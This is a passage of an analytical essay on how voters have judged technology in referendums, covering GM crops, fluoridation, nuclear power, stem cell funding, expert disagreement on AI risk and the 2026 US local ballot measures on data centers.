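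More people came to expect cures. The share of eligible voters who agreed that gene technology offered new ways to fight AIDS, cancer and other diseases rose from 57 percent in 1992 to 77 percent in 1998. Florianne Koechlin, one of the initiative's leaders, told BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, that medical issues had dominated the debate and caused the defeat. She was still sure that a large majority didn't want the technology in food or farming, and in 2005 voters did approve a moratorium on growing genetically modified crops.

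Parliament, the government, the drug companies and most prominent scientists all recommended a no vote, so the result can't show which of them voters followed. Some doctors formed a committee in favor of the ban, so its supporters could also cite experts. The Social Democrats recommended a yes vote, but both of their government ministers opposed the initiative, and only 46 percent of the party's supporters voted for it.

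The scientists also had an interest in the result, because the ban would have stopped some of their research. Menzi reports that the campaign led to a formal complaint against several professors who took part. Voters had no easy way to separate the scientists' judgment about the medical benefits from their wish to continue their research, though that interest doesn't mean the scientists were wrong.

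### Arguments or party positions?

Scientists' advice usually reaches voters during a campaign in which parties also take sides. Kriesi and Colombo (2017), in *Party, policy*, tried to separate the influence of the arguments from that of the parties. They interviewed about 1,000 Swiss citizens at the start of each of two referendum campaigns and again just after the vote. One referendum was on stricter asylum rules, a familiar subject, and the other on a technical reform of corporate tax. People rated the main arguments on both sides and said how likely they were ever to vote for each party.

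Voters' views of the arguments and their party preferences both mattered. At the start of the tax campaign, people whose views of the arguments were one standard deviation more favorable were 41 percentage points more likely to support the reform. The same difference in party preference corresponded to 16 points. By the end, the figures were 54 and 15 points. The two scales measure different things, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but voters clearly weren't just copying their party.

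The parties also affected which arguments people believed. Among people who knew their party's position, supporters of opposing parties moved apart during the campaign even if they had started with the same view of the arguments. The gap between the two ends of the party spectrum was about 12 percent of the scale for the asylum law and 19 percent for the tax reform. Kriesi and Colombo can't rule out that some people decided how to vote and then adopted arguments to justify it. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, they conclude that giving voters more information won't necessarily help, since voters interpret it in their party's favor.

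Newer research is divided on what happens when a party's position conflicts with a voter's own view of a measure. In *How Party Cues and Argument Positions Interact to Shape Voters' Choices*, Barbieri, Petitpas and Sciarini found that people in two Swiss and two Californian votes followed their own view unless it was weak. The researchers had expected voters to follow their party. But *Betting on Partisanship* (2025), an experiment on a Californian initiative about online sports betting, found that partisanship biased how people responded to information. Barbieri's thesis, *How People Make Up their Minds* (2025), covers both lines of research and concludes that voters choose what to rely on according to how strongly they feel about the issue.

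Few people feel strongly about the difference between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. If the main parties took opposite sides on a compute threshold, many voters would probably adopt their party's position and then find its experts more convincing.

### Fluoride in drinking water

Many American cities add a little fluoride to tap water to prevent tooth decay. Dental and medical organizations have supported this for decades, but voters have often rejected it. Portland, Oregon, voted against it 60 percent to 40 in 2013. All five city commissioners and many health groups were in favor, and supporters had raised three times as much money as opponents (Reason, *Portland, Ore., Votes Against Water Fluoridation*). In November 2012, voters in Wichita, Kansas, rejected a fluoridation measure that local doctors and dentists supported (Otto, 2012, *Battles over water fluoridation spread across the country*).

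These defeats understate voters' trust in dentists. The American Dental Association (2025) maintains that U.S. fluoridation votes succeed more often than they fail. The association is a party to the dispute, but votes also tend to take place where somebody has organized opposition, so they aren't a fair sample of towns. A popular count lists more than 70 communities that have rejected fluoridation since 2010, but the Campaign for Dental Health objects in *How Common Is Fluoridation?* (2025) that many of them are outside the United States.

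The default may have mattered as well. In ADA News' *ADA program helps voters reject anti-fluoridation measure*, the dental association credits a postcard campaign with helping to keep fluoride in the water of Rutland City, Vermont. Eight months later, two Oregon towns voted against fluoride, as OPB reports in *2 Oregon ballot measures tied to fluoride in drinking water fail* (2024). In all three towns, and in Portland, the no side won:

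| Town | Fluoride before the vote | What a no vote meant | Share voting no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland, 2013 | No | Keep it out | 60% |
| Rutland City, March 2024 | Yes | Keep it in | 60% |
| Hillsboro, November 2024 | No | Keep it out | 58% |
| Lebanon, November 2024 | Yes | Take it out | 52% |

Rutland City and Lebanon both had fluoridated water, but a yes vote would have ended fluoridation in Rutland City and continued it in Lebanon. Four towns are weak evidence, and their voters differ in many ways. But the Lebanon result was close enough that asking the question the other way round might have changed it. The dental association lists confusing ballot language among the reasons votes fail.

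Voters may also have had trouble seeing how broadly professionals agreed, because seeing health professionals on both sides can make experts look evenly divided. The Campaign for Dental Health's *Helpful Lessons from CWF Referenda* describes a study of more than 200 local news articles and editorials over 57 years, which found that coverage generally balanced arguments for and against fluoridation. Some opponents also had credentials. In Hillsboro, Rick North, a former head of the American Cancer Society's Oregon chapter, told OPB that voters had recognized that fluoridation was neither safe nor effective.

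Some opponents objected instead that the city shouldn't put something in everyone's water for the sake of their health. People can hold this view and still accept everything dentists say about tooth decay, since they may prefer to get their fluoride from toothpaste. Research on Portland and Wichita suggests that opposition came from the libertarian right and the environmental left rather than the political center.

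Scientists have since taken one of the opponents' fears more seriously. In August 2024 the US National Toxicology Program concluded with moderate confidence that water with more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per liter is associated with lower IQ in children. ADA News' *Oregon town rejects water fluoridation* reports that opponents in Hillsboro cited research on concentrations higher than the usual American level of 0.7 milligrams. The program found too little evidence to say whether 0.7 milligrams affects IQ.

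The safety margin is therefore narrower than many people would like, but the evidence doesn't show that ordinary fluoridation harms children. The benefit has also shrunk, probably because most people now use fluoride toothpaste. A 2024 review by Cochrane, a network that evaluates medical evidence, estimated from studies since 1975 that fluoridation may prevent about a quarter of a decayed baby tooth per child. Portland's voters went against professional opinion when they rejected fluoridation in 2013. Later research suggests they gave up a smaller benefit than it seemed at the time, but it doesn't show that they were right about the danger.

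### Which AI experts could voters follow?

On fluoride, voters could at least find out what most dentists thought. AI researchers disagree much more about catastrophic risk. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

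Even experts' answers depend on wording. Some respondents estimated the chance that the same disaster would happen because humans could not control AI. Their median was 10 percent, although loss of control is only one way AI could cause the disaster. The survey's combined forecast also gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. In a referendum campaign, each side could truthfully cite the same group of experts for the date it preferred.

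The researchers answered in late 2023, and many would presumably give different dates now because AI has advanced so much since then. But time and discussion don't necessarily bring people closer on risk. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics debate the risk for eight weeks. The worried group were AI specialists, while most of the skeptics had excellent records of forecasting other events. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability that an AI catastrophe would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects by 2100 was 20 percent, and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent.

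Someone who would accept a risk of one in 200 in return for better medicine would reach opposite decisions depending on which estimate they used. The skeptics' estimate is well below that limit, and the worried group's is 40 times the limit. The estimates also cover all AI until the end of the century. A voter deciding on one model would need to know how much that model adds to the risk, which is probably harder to estimate.

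In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggests that a layperson choosing between rival experts look at how well they answer each other's arguments, how many other experts agree with them, and their credentials, interests and track records. Credentials are little help in judging the risks of AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for their work on neural networks. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within three decades at 10 to 20 percent, and Bengio is also very worried, but LeCun has dismissed such fears as nonsense.

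Counting how many experts agree also has limits. Goldman points out that extra experts add little evidence if they just repeat what others think, and an electorate that follows one shared cue is only about as accurate as that cue.

Track records are more informative, but nobody has one for predicting human extinction. The best substitute is a record of predicting AI progress. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave an 8.6 percent chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and skilled general forecasters gave 2.3 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The specialists came closer, but both groups' estimates were far too low. Someone who predicts AI progress well may also still misjudge how dangerous it is.

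### Experts who work for developers

Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that sell them. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson report that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Employees may own shares in their company, and even those who don't might lose their jobs if voters banned its next model.

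Companies can also discourage former employees from speaking. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on the practice, OpenAI dropped it and said it would not take anyone's shares. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter arguing that confidentiality agreements still prevented staff from warning the public.

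A voter could respond by trusting experts more when they speak against their own interests. Kokotajlo's warnings are more credible because he was willing to make sacrifices to give them, and so are Hinton's because he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. These sacrifices are evidence that both men are sincere, but they could still be wrong.

It can also be hard to tell which position an expert's interests favor. Anthropic gave up sales when it withheld Mythos, but by announcing the decision it also told customers and investors how powerful its models were. Independent safety researchers have interests too, because their funding depends partly on donors and governments believing the risk is serious.

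If voters ignored every expert with a conflict of interest, they would have few left who have studied the newest models closely. An official voter guide could instead print several experts' estimates next to their employers, shareholdings and funding. It should give the whole range, because averaging estimates of 20 percent and 0.12 percent gives about 10 percent, which neither group believes.

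## How long did votes on technology last, and how do they look in hindsight?

In November 1978, Austrians voted on whether to switch on a finished nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf, northwest of Vienna. The plant had taken about six years to build. Parliament had passed a law allowing it to operate, but 50.47 percent of voters rejected the law on a turnout of 64.12 percent. The margin was 30,068 votes out of nearly 3.2 million. The plant never opened, and Austria still has no nuclear power 48 years later.

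### Austria's unopened reactor

In Vorarlberg, the state farthest from the Zwentendorf plant, 84.4 percent voted no. Many people there had already campaigned against a planned Swiss plant just across the border. Without Vorarlberg, the yes side would have won with 50.9 percent. In Lower Austria, where Zwentendorf is, 50.8 percent voted to open the plant.

Some voters were also thinking about the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat who supported the plant. He hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave conservatives who liked nuclear power a reason to vote no. He lost the vote but stayed in office, and won the next year's election with a larger majority.

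Parliament banned nuclear power a month after the referendum. In 1980 about 420,000 people signed a petition to open the plant, and supporters tried again in parliament in 1985 but failed. The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 ended these attempts. In 1999 parliament put the ban into the constitution, so lifting it now takes a two-thirds majority.

A coal plant at nearby Dürnrohr took over much of Zwentendorf's role in the 1980s and burned coal until 2019. At 80 percent of its capacity, the reactor would have produced about 5 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Markandya and Wilkinson estimated in The Lancet in 2007 that coal power in Europe causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mainly through air pollution, and that nuclear power causes fewer than 0.1. Their nuclear figure leaves out Chernobyl, but estimates that include it are still far below those for coal.

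Replacing all of Zwentendorf's output with average European coal power would therefore have caused about 120 deaths a year. The real number was much lower, because Dürnrohr had better filters than most coal plants and often ran below capacity, and Austria also used more hydropower and imports. The no vote probably still harmed people's health more than opening the plant would have.

### Italy's two votes after two accidents

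Italians voted on nuclear power in November 1987, about 18 months after Chernobyl. They can use a referendum to repeal a law but not to write one, so nobody asked them whether the country should close its reactors. They answered three narrower questions:

- Should a government committee lose its power to choose the site of a nuclear plant when a region failed to do so? (80.6 percent yes)
- Should the state stop paying municipalities that accept nuclear or coal plants? (79.7 percent yes)
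- Should ENEL, the state electricity company, lose its authority to take part in nuclear projects abroad? (71.9 percent yes)

Turnout was 65.1 percent. The three decisions did not require the government to close its reactors, but it closed them anyway and stopped work on an almost complete plant at Montalto di Castro, so by 1990 Italy had given up nuclear power. In 2004 Parliament lifted the one explicit limit on ENEL, letting the company back into foreign nuclear projects, and it went on to buy stakes in Slovak and Spanish reactors.

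About 13 percent of the ballots on the nuclear questions were blank or invalid. Two questions about judges and government ministers had just as many that day, so confusion over the technical wording probably wasn't the cause.

In 2009, Silvio Berlusconi's government passed a law to bring nuclear power back to Italy. Opponents had already forced a referendum on it when the Fukushima accident began in March 2011. The government suspended its plans and rewrote the law, and Berlusconi admitted that he wanted to avoid a vote that would rule out nuclear power for many years. Italy's highest court of appeal applied the referendum question to the rewritten law, and the vote went ahead on June 12 and 13, 2011.

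Roughly 94 percent voted to repeal the law. Published turnout figures differ because some include the eligible voters living abroad, who numbered about 3.3 million and mostly didn't take part. Turnout was just under 55 percent with them and about 57 percent without them, and either figure meets Italy's 50 percent quorum. Berlusconi had announced that he wouldn't vote, but a boycott could not have worked, because yes voters alone made up 50.7 percent of the whole electorate.

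Even this result has not kept nuclear power off the agenda. In October 2025, Giorgia Meloni's government approved a bill that would let it write a new nuclear law, mainly for small modern reactors. Italy's Constitutional Court has held that parliament may not simply restore what voters repealed, but it makes an exception when political or factual circumstances have changed. The government can point to new reactor designs and to the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

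Italy burns gas for a large part of its electricity and imports roughly another 15 percent, some of it from French nuclear plants. The 1987 decision left the country more exposed when gas prices soared in 2022. The harm from the 2011 vote is less clear. ENEL had been planning to build EPRs, a French reactor design, and France's own EPR at Flamanville started up 12 years late and far over budget. If the Italian reactors had been similarly delayed, they might not have been ready for the 2022 crisis.

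### Six Swiss votes and a seventh in February

Italians voted on details of nuclear law, and the result led the country to abandon nuclear power, although no ballot paper had mentioned doing so. The Swiss have repeatedly voted separately on closing old plants and on building new ones.

| Date | Proposal | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| September 1990 | Phase out nuclear power | 47.1% |
| September 1990 | Build no new plants for ten years | 54.5% |
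| May 2003 | Phase out nuclear power | 33.7% |
| May 2003 | Renew the freeze for ten years and limit old plants' operating lives | 41.6% |
| November 2016 | Close every plant by 2029 | 45.8% |
| May 2017 | Adopt an energy law that bans new plants | 58.2% |

Swiss voters rejected every proposal to close working nuclear plants, but twice agreed not to build more. In 1990 they did both on the same day, and a ten-year freeze on new plants got about 130,000 more yes votes than a phase-out. The freeze did little harm to the electricity companies, since the most advanced project, at Kaiseraugst near Basel, had already collapsed in the late 1980s.

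The freeze ended on schedule in 2000, and in 2003 voters declined to renew it. Companies applied to build three new plants in 2008. On February 13, 2011, voters in the canton of Bern backed a replacement for the old plant at Mühleberg by 51 percent to 49 in an advisory vote. The Fukushima accident began less than four weeks later, and the Swiss government suspended all three applications within days.

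In 2016 the Greens proposed fixed closing dates for Switzerland's nuclear reactors. The Swiss government's *Popular Initiative “For an orderly withdrawal from the nuclear energy programme”* gives the dates as 2017 for Mühleberg and both reactors at Beznau, 2024 for Gösgen and 2029 for Leibstadt. The government warned that renewable energy could not replace the lost electricity quickly enough, so Switzerland would have to import more, often from coal plants. The plan needed a majority of both voters and cantons to pass, and Fortune (2016) reported that most cantons opposed it.

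Six months later, voters approved the ban on new plants, and only four of the 26 cantons voted against it, according to DW's *Swiss referendum on nuclear phaseout*. The ban was part of a large energy law that also promoted renewable energy and efficiency, so the 58.2 percent who voted yes may not all have wanted the ban. The government had decided against new plants soon after Fukushima, but the law then took six years to reach the ballot, so voters weren't acting in a panic.

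The ban lasted nine years before parliament voted to remove it. UVEK, the energy ministry, gives its reasons for removing the ban in *Indirekter Gegenvorschlag (Änderung des Kernenergiegesetzes) zur Volksinitiative «Jederzeit Strom für alle»* (2024). Switzerland has since committed itself to net-zero emissions by 2050, which rules out gas plants as the backup the old strategy relied on. Its population is growing, electric cars and heating will need more power, and the war in Ukraine has made imports less secure. Legal objections have also held up many hydropower, wind and solar projects. Most of these changes came after 2017, although voters could have foreseen some of them.

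The pressure to lift the ban on new nuclear plants came from a popular initiative, "Stop the Blackout", whose supporters submitted 125,830 valid signatures in 2024. The government opposed the initiative's constitutional amendment but offered to delete the ban from ordinary law. In June 2026 the lower house agreed by 108 votes to 87, according to World Radio Switzerland's *Parliament now says yes to nuclear power*. Euronews (2026) reports that both houses want to authorize a new plant only if its financing is secure.

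Opponents then had until October 8 to gather 50,000 signatures for a referendum. They submitted 131,793 on October 6, according to Greenpeace Suisse's *Référendum contre la Loi sur l’énergie nucléaire déposé* (2026). The vote is on February 28, 2027. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027* lists the Greens, the Social Democrats, the Green Liberals and some members of the Centre Party among the opponents. World Nuclear News' *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors* (2026) reports that 53 percent favored the government's plan to lift the ban in an online poll in September 2024, long before the campaign.

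Construction is unlikely to start soon, whichever side wins. Nein zu neuen AKW's *Abstimmung am 28. Februar 2027* (2026), a statement from the opponents' coalition, quotes the head of production at the electricity company BKW, who called new plants unrealistic under present conditions and put their cost near the top of a range of 10 to 40 billion francs. BKW still belongs to the alliance campaigning for a yes vote, which is consistent with this view because a company may want to keep an option it doesn't expect to use. A specific new plant would also need a license from the government and parliament, and UVEK notes that citizens could demand a referendum on that too.

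The 2016 decision to keep the old plants looks good so far. Nuclear power supplied 27.2 percent of the electricity Switzerland generated in 2025, according to News.at's *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf* (2026), and none of the plants has had a serious accident. Under the Greens' plan, only Leibstadt would still be running. The 2017 ban has made less difference, because nobody has a project it could have stopped. Its main harm may be a loss of skills. UVEK argues that the ban discourages students from entering the field, which would leave Switzerland short of engineers for its existing reactors too.

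### A five-year ban that has lasted 21 years

In November 2005, 55.7 percent of Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on farming genetically modified crops and animals. Every canton voted in favor. Seven years earlier, voters had rejected a much broader ban that would have affected medical research. The moratorium did not cover research or imports, so drug companies had little reason to spend heavily against it.

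The government used the time to fund a research program on the benefits and risks of modified plants. In 2012 the researchers reported no evidence that the crops then in commercial use harmed health or the environment. They also expected only small economic benefits for Swiss farmers.

Parliament has extended the moratorium five times, most recently until the end of 2030. New evidence about safety evidently wasn't enough to end it. Swiss farmers sell expensive food partly on its reputation for being natural, and few of them see much to gain from modified crops. Politicians could please farmers and consumers by extending the moratorium for a few more years, with little obvious downside, while ending it would have caused a political dispute.

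Since then the dispute has moved to newer methods such as gene editing, which the government wants to treat less strictly. Opponents needed 100,000 signatures in 18 months for an initiative to add strict rules on gene technology in food to the constitution, but they fell short. Swissinfo's *Legal complaint after Swiss food safety initiative fails* (2026) reports that they filed a complaint, claiming that thousands of signatures had gone missing. Even without the complaint, the shortfall would be weak evidence that the Swiss now accept modified food, because a signature drive also depends on money and organization.

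### California bets on stem cells

Most of these votes restricted a technology, but in November 2004 Californians voted to fund one. Proposition 71, which passed with 59 percent of the vote, let the state borrow $3 billion for stem cell research at a time when the federal government paid for very little work on human embryonic cells. It also created a state agency to hand out grants and put a right to do stem cell research into the state constitution.

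Supporters' advertisements presented the measure as a route to cures for diabetes, Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease and spinal injuries. The campaign also commissioned an economic study, which forecast $6.4 billion to $12.6 billion in extra state revenue and health savings, including at least $537 million in royalties from inventions. With interest, the bonds would cost about $6 billion, so voters could believe that the program would pay for itself.

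The San Francisco Chronicle found that by 2018 the state had received one royalty payment of about $190,000. When the agency asked voters for more money in 2020, it had supported more than 60 clinical trials, but none had produced an approved cure for any of the diseases in the advertisements. A study for the agency credited it with more than 50,000 jobs, but that is weak evidence that the research was worthwhile, because spending $3 billion on almost anything creates jobs.

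The agency did help pay for some successes, including a gene therapy for babies born with almost no immune system because they lack an enzyme called ADA. Doctors take blood-forming stem cells from the child, insert a working gene and put the cells back. In 2021, researchers reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that this had worked in 48 of 50 children. The company that had licensed the treatment then stopped developing it, partly because so few children have the disease.

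In 2020, 51 percent of voters approved Proposition 14, which authorized another $5.5 billion. By then, the original reason for the program had mostly disappeared. Researchers had learned to make similar cells without embryos, and President Obama had relaxed the federal funding rules in 2009. But the program had created a group of universities, scientists and patients who wanted it to continue. Robert Klein, the property developer who led the 2004 campaign, led this one too.

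Voters may have made a reasonable bet in 2004, even though few cures have followed and the odds they heard were greatly exaggerated. Most medical research fails, and a program with a small chance of curing diabetes could be worth $3 billion. The royalty forecast is harder to defend, because states rarely earn much from research grants, and critics pointed this out at the time.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

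The same distinction between a decision and its outcome applies to Zwentendorf. German reactors of the same type, such as Isar 1 near Munich, ran for about 30 years each without a serious accident. That record is too short to show that Austrians were wrong to be afraid.

In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study, led by the physicist Norman Rasmussen, estimated the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Four German plants of this type ran for a total of about 120 years. At Rasmussen's estimate, the chance of no meltdown in that time is 99.4 percent. If the real risk was ten times higher, or 1 in 2,000, the chance is still (1 − 1/2,000)¹²⁰, or about 94 percent, so the plants would almost certainly have looked safe either way.

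The worldwide record is more informative. Power reactors have run for a total of about 20,000 years, and at least five have melted down since 1979: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown for every 4,000 years of operation, five times Rasmussen's estimate. The comparison is rough, since Chernobyl's design was unusually dangerous and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Still, Austrians had some reason to distrust the official estimate, though they may have been wrong to prefer coal.

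The same difficulty would be greater with a frontier AI model, because there is less time to build up a record. Developers replace a model within months, whereas reactors of one type run for decades.

Here is how seven of the votes do on the four yardsticks.

| Vote | Evidence of the time | Outcome so far | Informed preferences | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria 1978, against opening Zwentendorf | Experts disagreed, especially about nuclear waste | Probably worse, because coal replaced some of the power | Doubtful, since some people were voting on Kreisky | In force for 48 years |
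| Italy 1987, against parts of its nuclear law | Chernobyl's reactor was very unlike Italy's | More reliance on gas, oil and imports | Unclear, since no question mentioned closing plants | 22 years until parliament reversed course |
| Italy 2011, against a nuclear revival | Fukushima's reactors were much older than the planned ones | Mixed: more gas, but no risk of EPR delays | Unclear, three months after an accident | 14 years until the government approved its bill |
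| Switzerland 2016, against early closure | Fitted the official warnings about supply | Good | Probably met, since voters had decided similarly in 1990 and 2003 | In force for 10 years |
| Switzerland 2017, for a ban on new plants | Reasonable, since new plants were very expensive | Little effect | Unclear, since the ban was part of a larger law | Parliament voted to lift it after 9 years |
| Switzerland 2005, for a moratorium on modified crops | Against most scientists' view of safety | Small costs and few clear benefits | Unclear, but no canton disagreed | In force for 21 years |
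| California 2004, for stem cell funding | Research was promising, but cures were not close | Some successes, far fewer than promised | Doubtful, given the exaggerated forecasts | Renewed after 16 years |

The judgments about informed preferences are the least certain, because nobody gave a random sample of these voters balanced evidence and asked them again. Some of the outcomes could also change, for example if a Swiss reactor had a serious accident next year.

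These votes also can't show how well the public judges technology in general, because only contested technologies reach a ballot. Nuclear referendums often followed an accident, when the public was most afraid and campaigners found it easiest to get support. It would be fairer to compare these votes with what legislatures did in the same situation. Germany's parliament decided in 2011, without a referendum, to close all the country's reactors, and the last three shut in April 2023. Germany's elected politicians therefore reacted to Fukushima at least as strongly as Swiss voters did.

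### What makes a result last?

A large majority doesn't seem to make a vote last much longer. The Austrian vote was the closest of the seven and has lasted longest, while the Italian government set out to reverse a 94 percent vote after 14 years. Seven votes are too few to measure the effect of the margin, but they show that a landslide is neither necessary nor sufficient for a result to last.

Legal form matters more, though less than it first appears. Austria's ban is now in the constitution and hard to remove, but it had already lasted 21 years as an ordinary law and survived the most serious attempts to overturn it. The constitutional amendment protected a consensus that already existed. The Swiss ban of 2017 was an ordinary law, so a simple majority in parliament could vote to lift it. Its remaining protection is the right of 50,000 citizens to send parliament's decision back to the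 voters.

People are much less willing to give up a technology once they depend on it. Swiss voters refused three times to shut their reactors, and Sweden was still running reactors decades after its 1980 vote to phase them out. Austria's Zwentendorf plant was finished but had never supplied electricity, so Austrians could easily do without it. Italy did close working plants, but they had supplied less than 5 percent of its electricity. A limit on AI models that nobody has used yet would probably last longer than an order to withdraw one that hundreds of millions of people rely on for work.

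Accidents and crises have changed policy more than any argument. Chernobyl ended the campaign to open Zwentendorf, Fukushima stopped new plants in Italy and Switzerland, and the war in Ukraine revived interest in nuclear power in both countries. The accidents involved reactors abroad, sometimes of different designs. Events could change an AI law just as easily. A serious cyberattack using one company's model might lead voters to ban every model above a threshold, and news of a cure developed with a foreign model might lead them to lift the ban.

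How long a temporary ban lasts can depend on who has the power to renew it. The Swiss nuclear freeze of 1990 lapsed automatically, and its supporters lost the national vote they needed to renew it. Parliament could renew the moratorium on genetically modified crops with an ordinary law, so a measure that voters had approved for five years is on course to last 25. If voters approved a two-year limit on deploying AI models and let the legislature extend it by a simple majority, the limit could become permanent. If extending it required a new referendum, it might lapse just as the models became more dangerous.

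## What did American voters decide when AI data centers were on the ballot?

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centers, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. The side that wanted limits won 40 of them, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Ballotpedia, 2026). No other votes so far have dealt more directly with AI, but none of these measures concerned what a model may do or who may use it.

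### What was on the ballots

| Measure | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Passed |
| Partial ban, such as on large data centers only | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Passed |
| Zoning rules | 2 | Ohio | Passed |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin | Passed |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Ohio | Passed |
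| Advisory statement against data centers | 2 | Illinois | Passed |
| Advisory statement for data centers | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Failed |
| Rezoning of land for industry | 4 | Ohio | Failed |
| Permission to build on a particular site | 1 | Nevada | Failed |
| Terms for a village's talks with a developer | 1 | Ohio | Failed |
| Extra review of large industrial projects | 1 | North Dakota | Failed |

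Opponents of data centers won 27 contests in which they needed a yes vote and 13 in which they needed a no vote, so a habit of voting no can't explain these results. Their opposition was evidently strong enough to overcome any status quo bias.

More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). Nine of the 41 measures were advisory and several others only added conditions, so Mahoney overstates the results in writing that voters in every town except one either banned construction or halted all planned facilities.

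Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes several failed attempts by residents earlier in the year to put data center decisions to a vote. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that the city's tax incentives for a data center were not open to a referendum. In Joplin, Missouri, campaigners collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed. The council in Mason, Michigan, avoided a vote by repealing the ordinance that residents had challenged, and the mayor pointed out that the council could pass it again at its next meeting.

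### Counting the votes

Other trackers give different totals and categories, but the differences hardly affect the overall result. *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Redbud Consulting, a polling firm, counted 45 measures on November 3 and also found only one that went in favor of data centers. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio communities with outright bans, while Ballotpedia counts three and treats bans with narrow exceptions as partial.

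Mahoney reports that 77 percent of voters rejected data centers, but this claim is harder to check. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) calculates both a pooled share, which adds up all the votes, and the median share across measures. The two can differ widely. If 60 percent of 10,000 voters in a city favor limits, and 90 percent of 500 voters in each of two villages do, the pooled share is 63 percent and the median is 90 percent. Mahoney doesn't specify whether the 77 percent is a pooled share or a median, and Redbud's counts are not certified results.

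Turnout is also uncertain, because the tallies give the number of votes but not the share of the electorate that voted. The measures shared a ballot with the congressional elections, which usually draw many more voters than a separate local vote. In Harwood, North Dakota, 430 people voted on the measure. Published population figures for the town range from about 819 to 940, including children, so roughly half of all residents voted.

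The 41 places are not a random sample of American towns, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where a project has already angered people. But opposition is common elsewhere too. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes as Democrats swept Texas* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an NBC News exit poll in which 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

### The exceptions

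Harwood's vote was a weak endorsement of data centers. Voters rejected, by 325 to 105, an amendment that would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved any large industrial project. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the amendment would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data center that Applied Digital was already building there. Mayor Blake Hankey opposed the amendment because he thought it would cost a small city too much and burden other businesses.

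The amendment's opponents in Harwood were also organized. Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026) reports that the regional chamber of commerce joined a group of residents to pay for mailers against it. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the amendment, complained that the ballot summary made it sound more burdensome than it was. He said he would probably have voted no if he had read only the summary. One small town's vote can't establish why measures fail, but earlier research suggests that complicated proposals with well-funded opposition tend to struggle.

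On December 1, Clarksville, Arkansas, became the second town to side with the industry. Its voters let the city issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center already under construction, as Platt (2026) reports in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*. The bonds were split between two measures, which residents had forced onto the ballot with 425 signatures each. McCauley (2026) notes in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* that the measures concerned the project's financing and were not a direct vote on whether to build it. Including these two, supporters of limits had won 46 of the year's 49 measures by early December.

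### Port Washington votes on tax districts

The first of these votes took place on April 7, 2026, in Port Washington, a small Wisconsin city north of Milwaukee. Vantage was building a $15 billion data center campus there, with President Trump's support. Residents collected signatures for an ordinance on tax incremental districts, in which a city pays for roads, pipes and other work and recovers the money from the extra property tax from new development. Under the ordinance, voters must approve any new district with a base value of at least $10 million or project costs above $10 million. It passed with 66 percent of the vote, 2,710 to 1,371.

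The ordinance applies to any kind of development, but its sponsors saw it as a way to fight data centers. *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) reports that one sponsor, Christine Le Jeune, said other communities could copy it. Janesville, also in Wisconsin, approved a similar rule in November for a single site, where any development costing more than $450 million now needs voter approval.

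The vote did not stop the Vantage campus, which had prompted it, because the ordinance gives residents a say only over large subsidies in future districts. A separate lawsuit against the campus's own incentives failed in September (Schulz, 2026, *Judge dismisses lawsuit challenging Port Washington data center TID*). The following month, a judge upheld the ordinance, which a regional chamber of commerce had sued to block (Miston, 2026, *Port Washington data center, judge upholds voter approval ordinance*).

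### Monterey Park bans data centers

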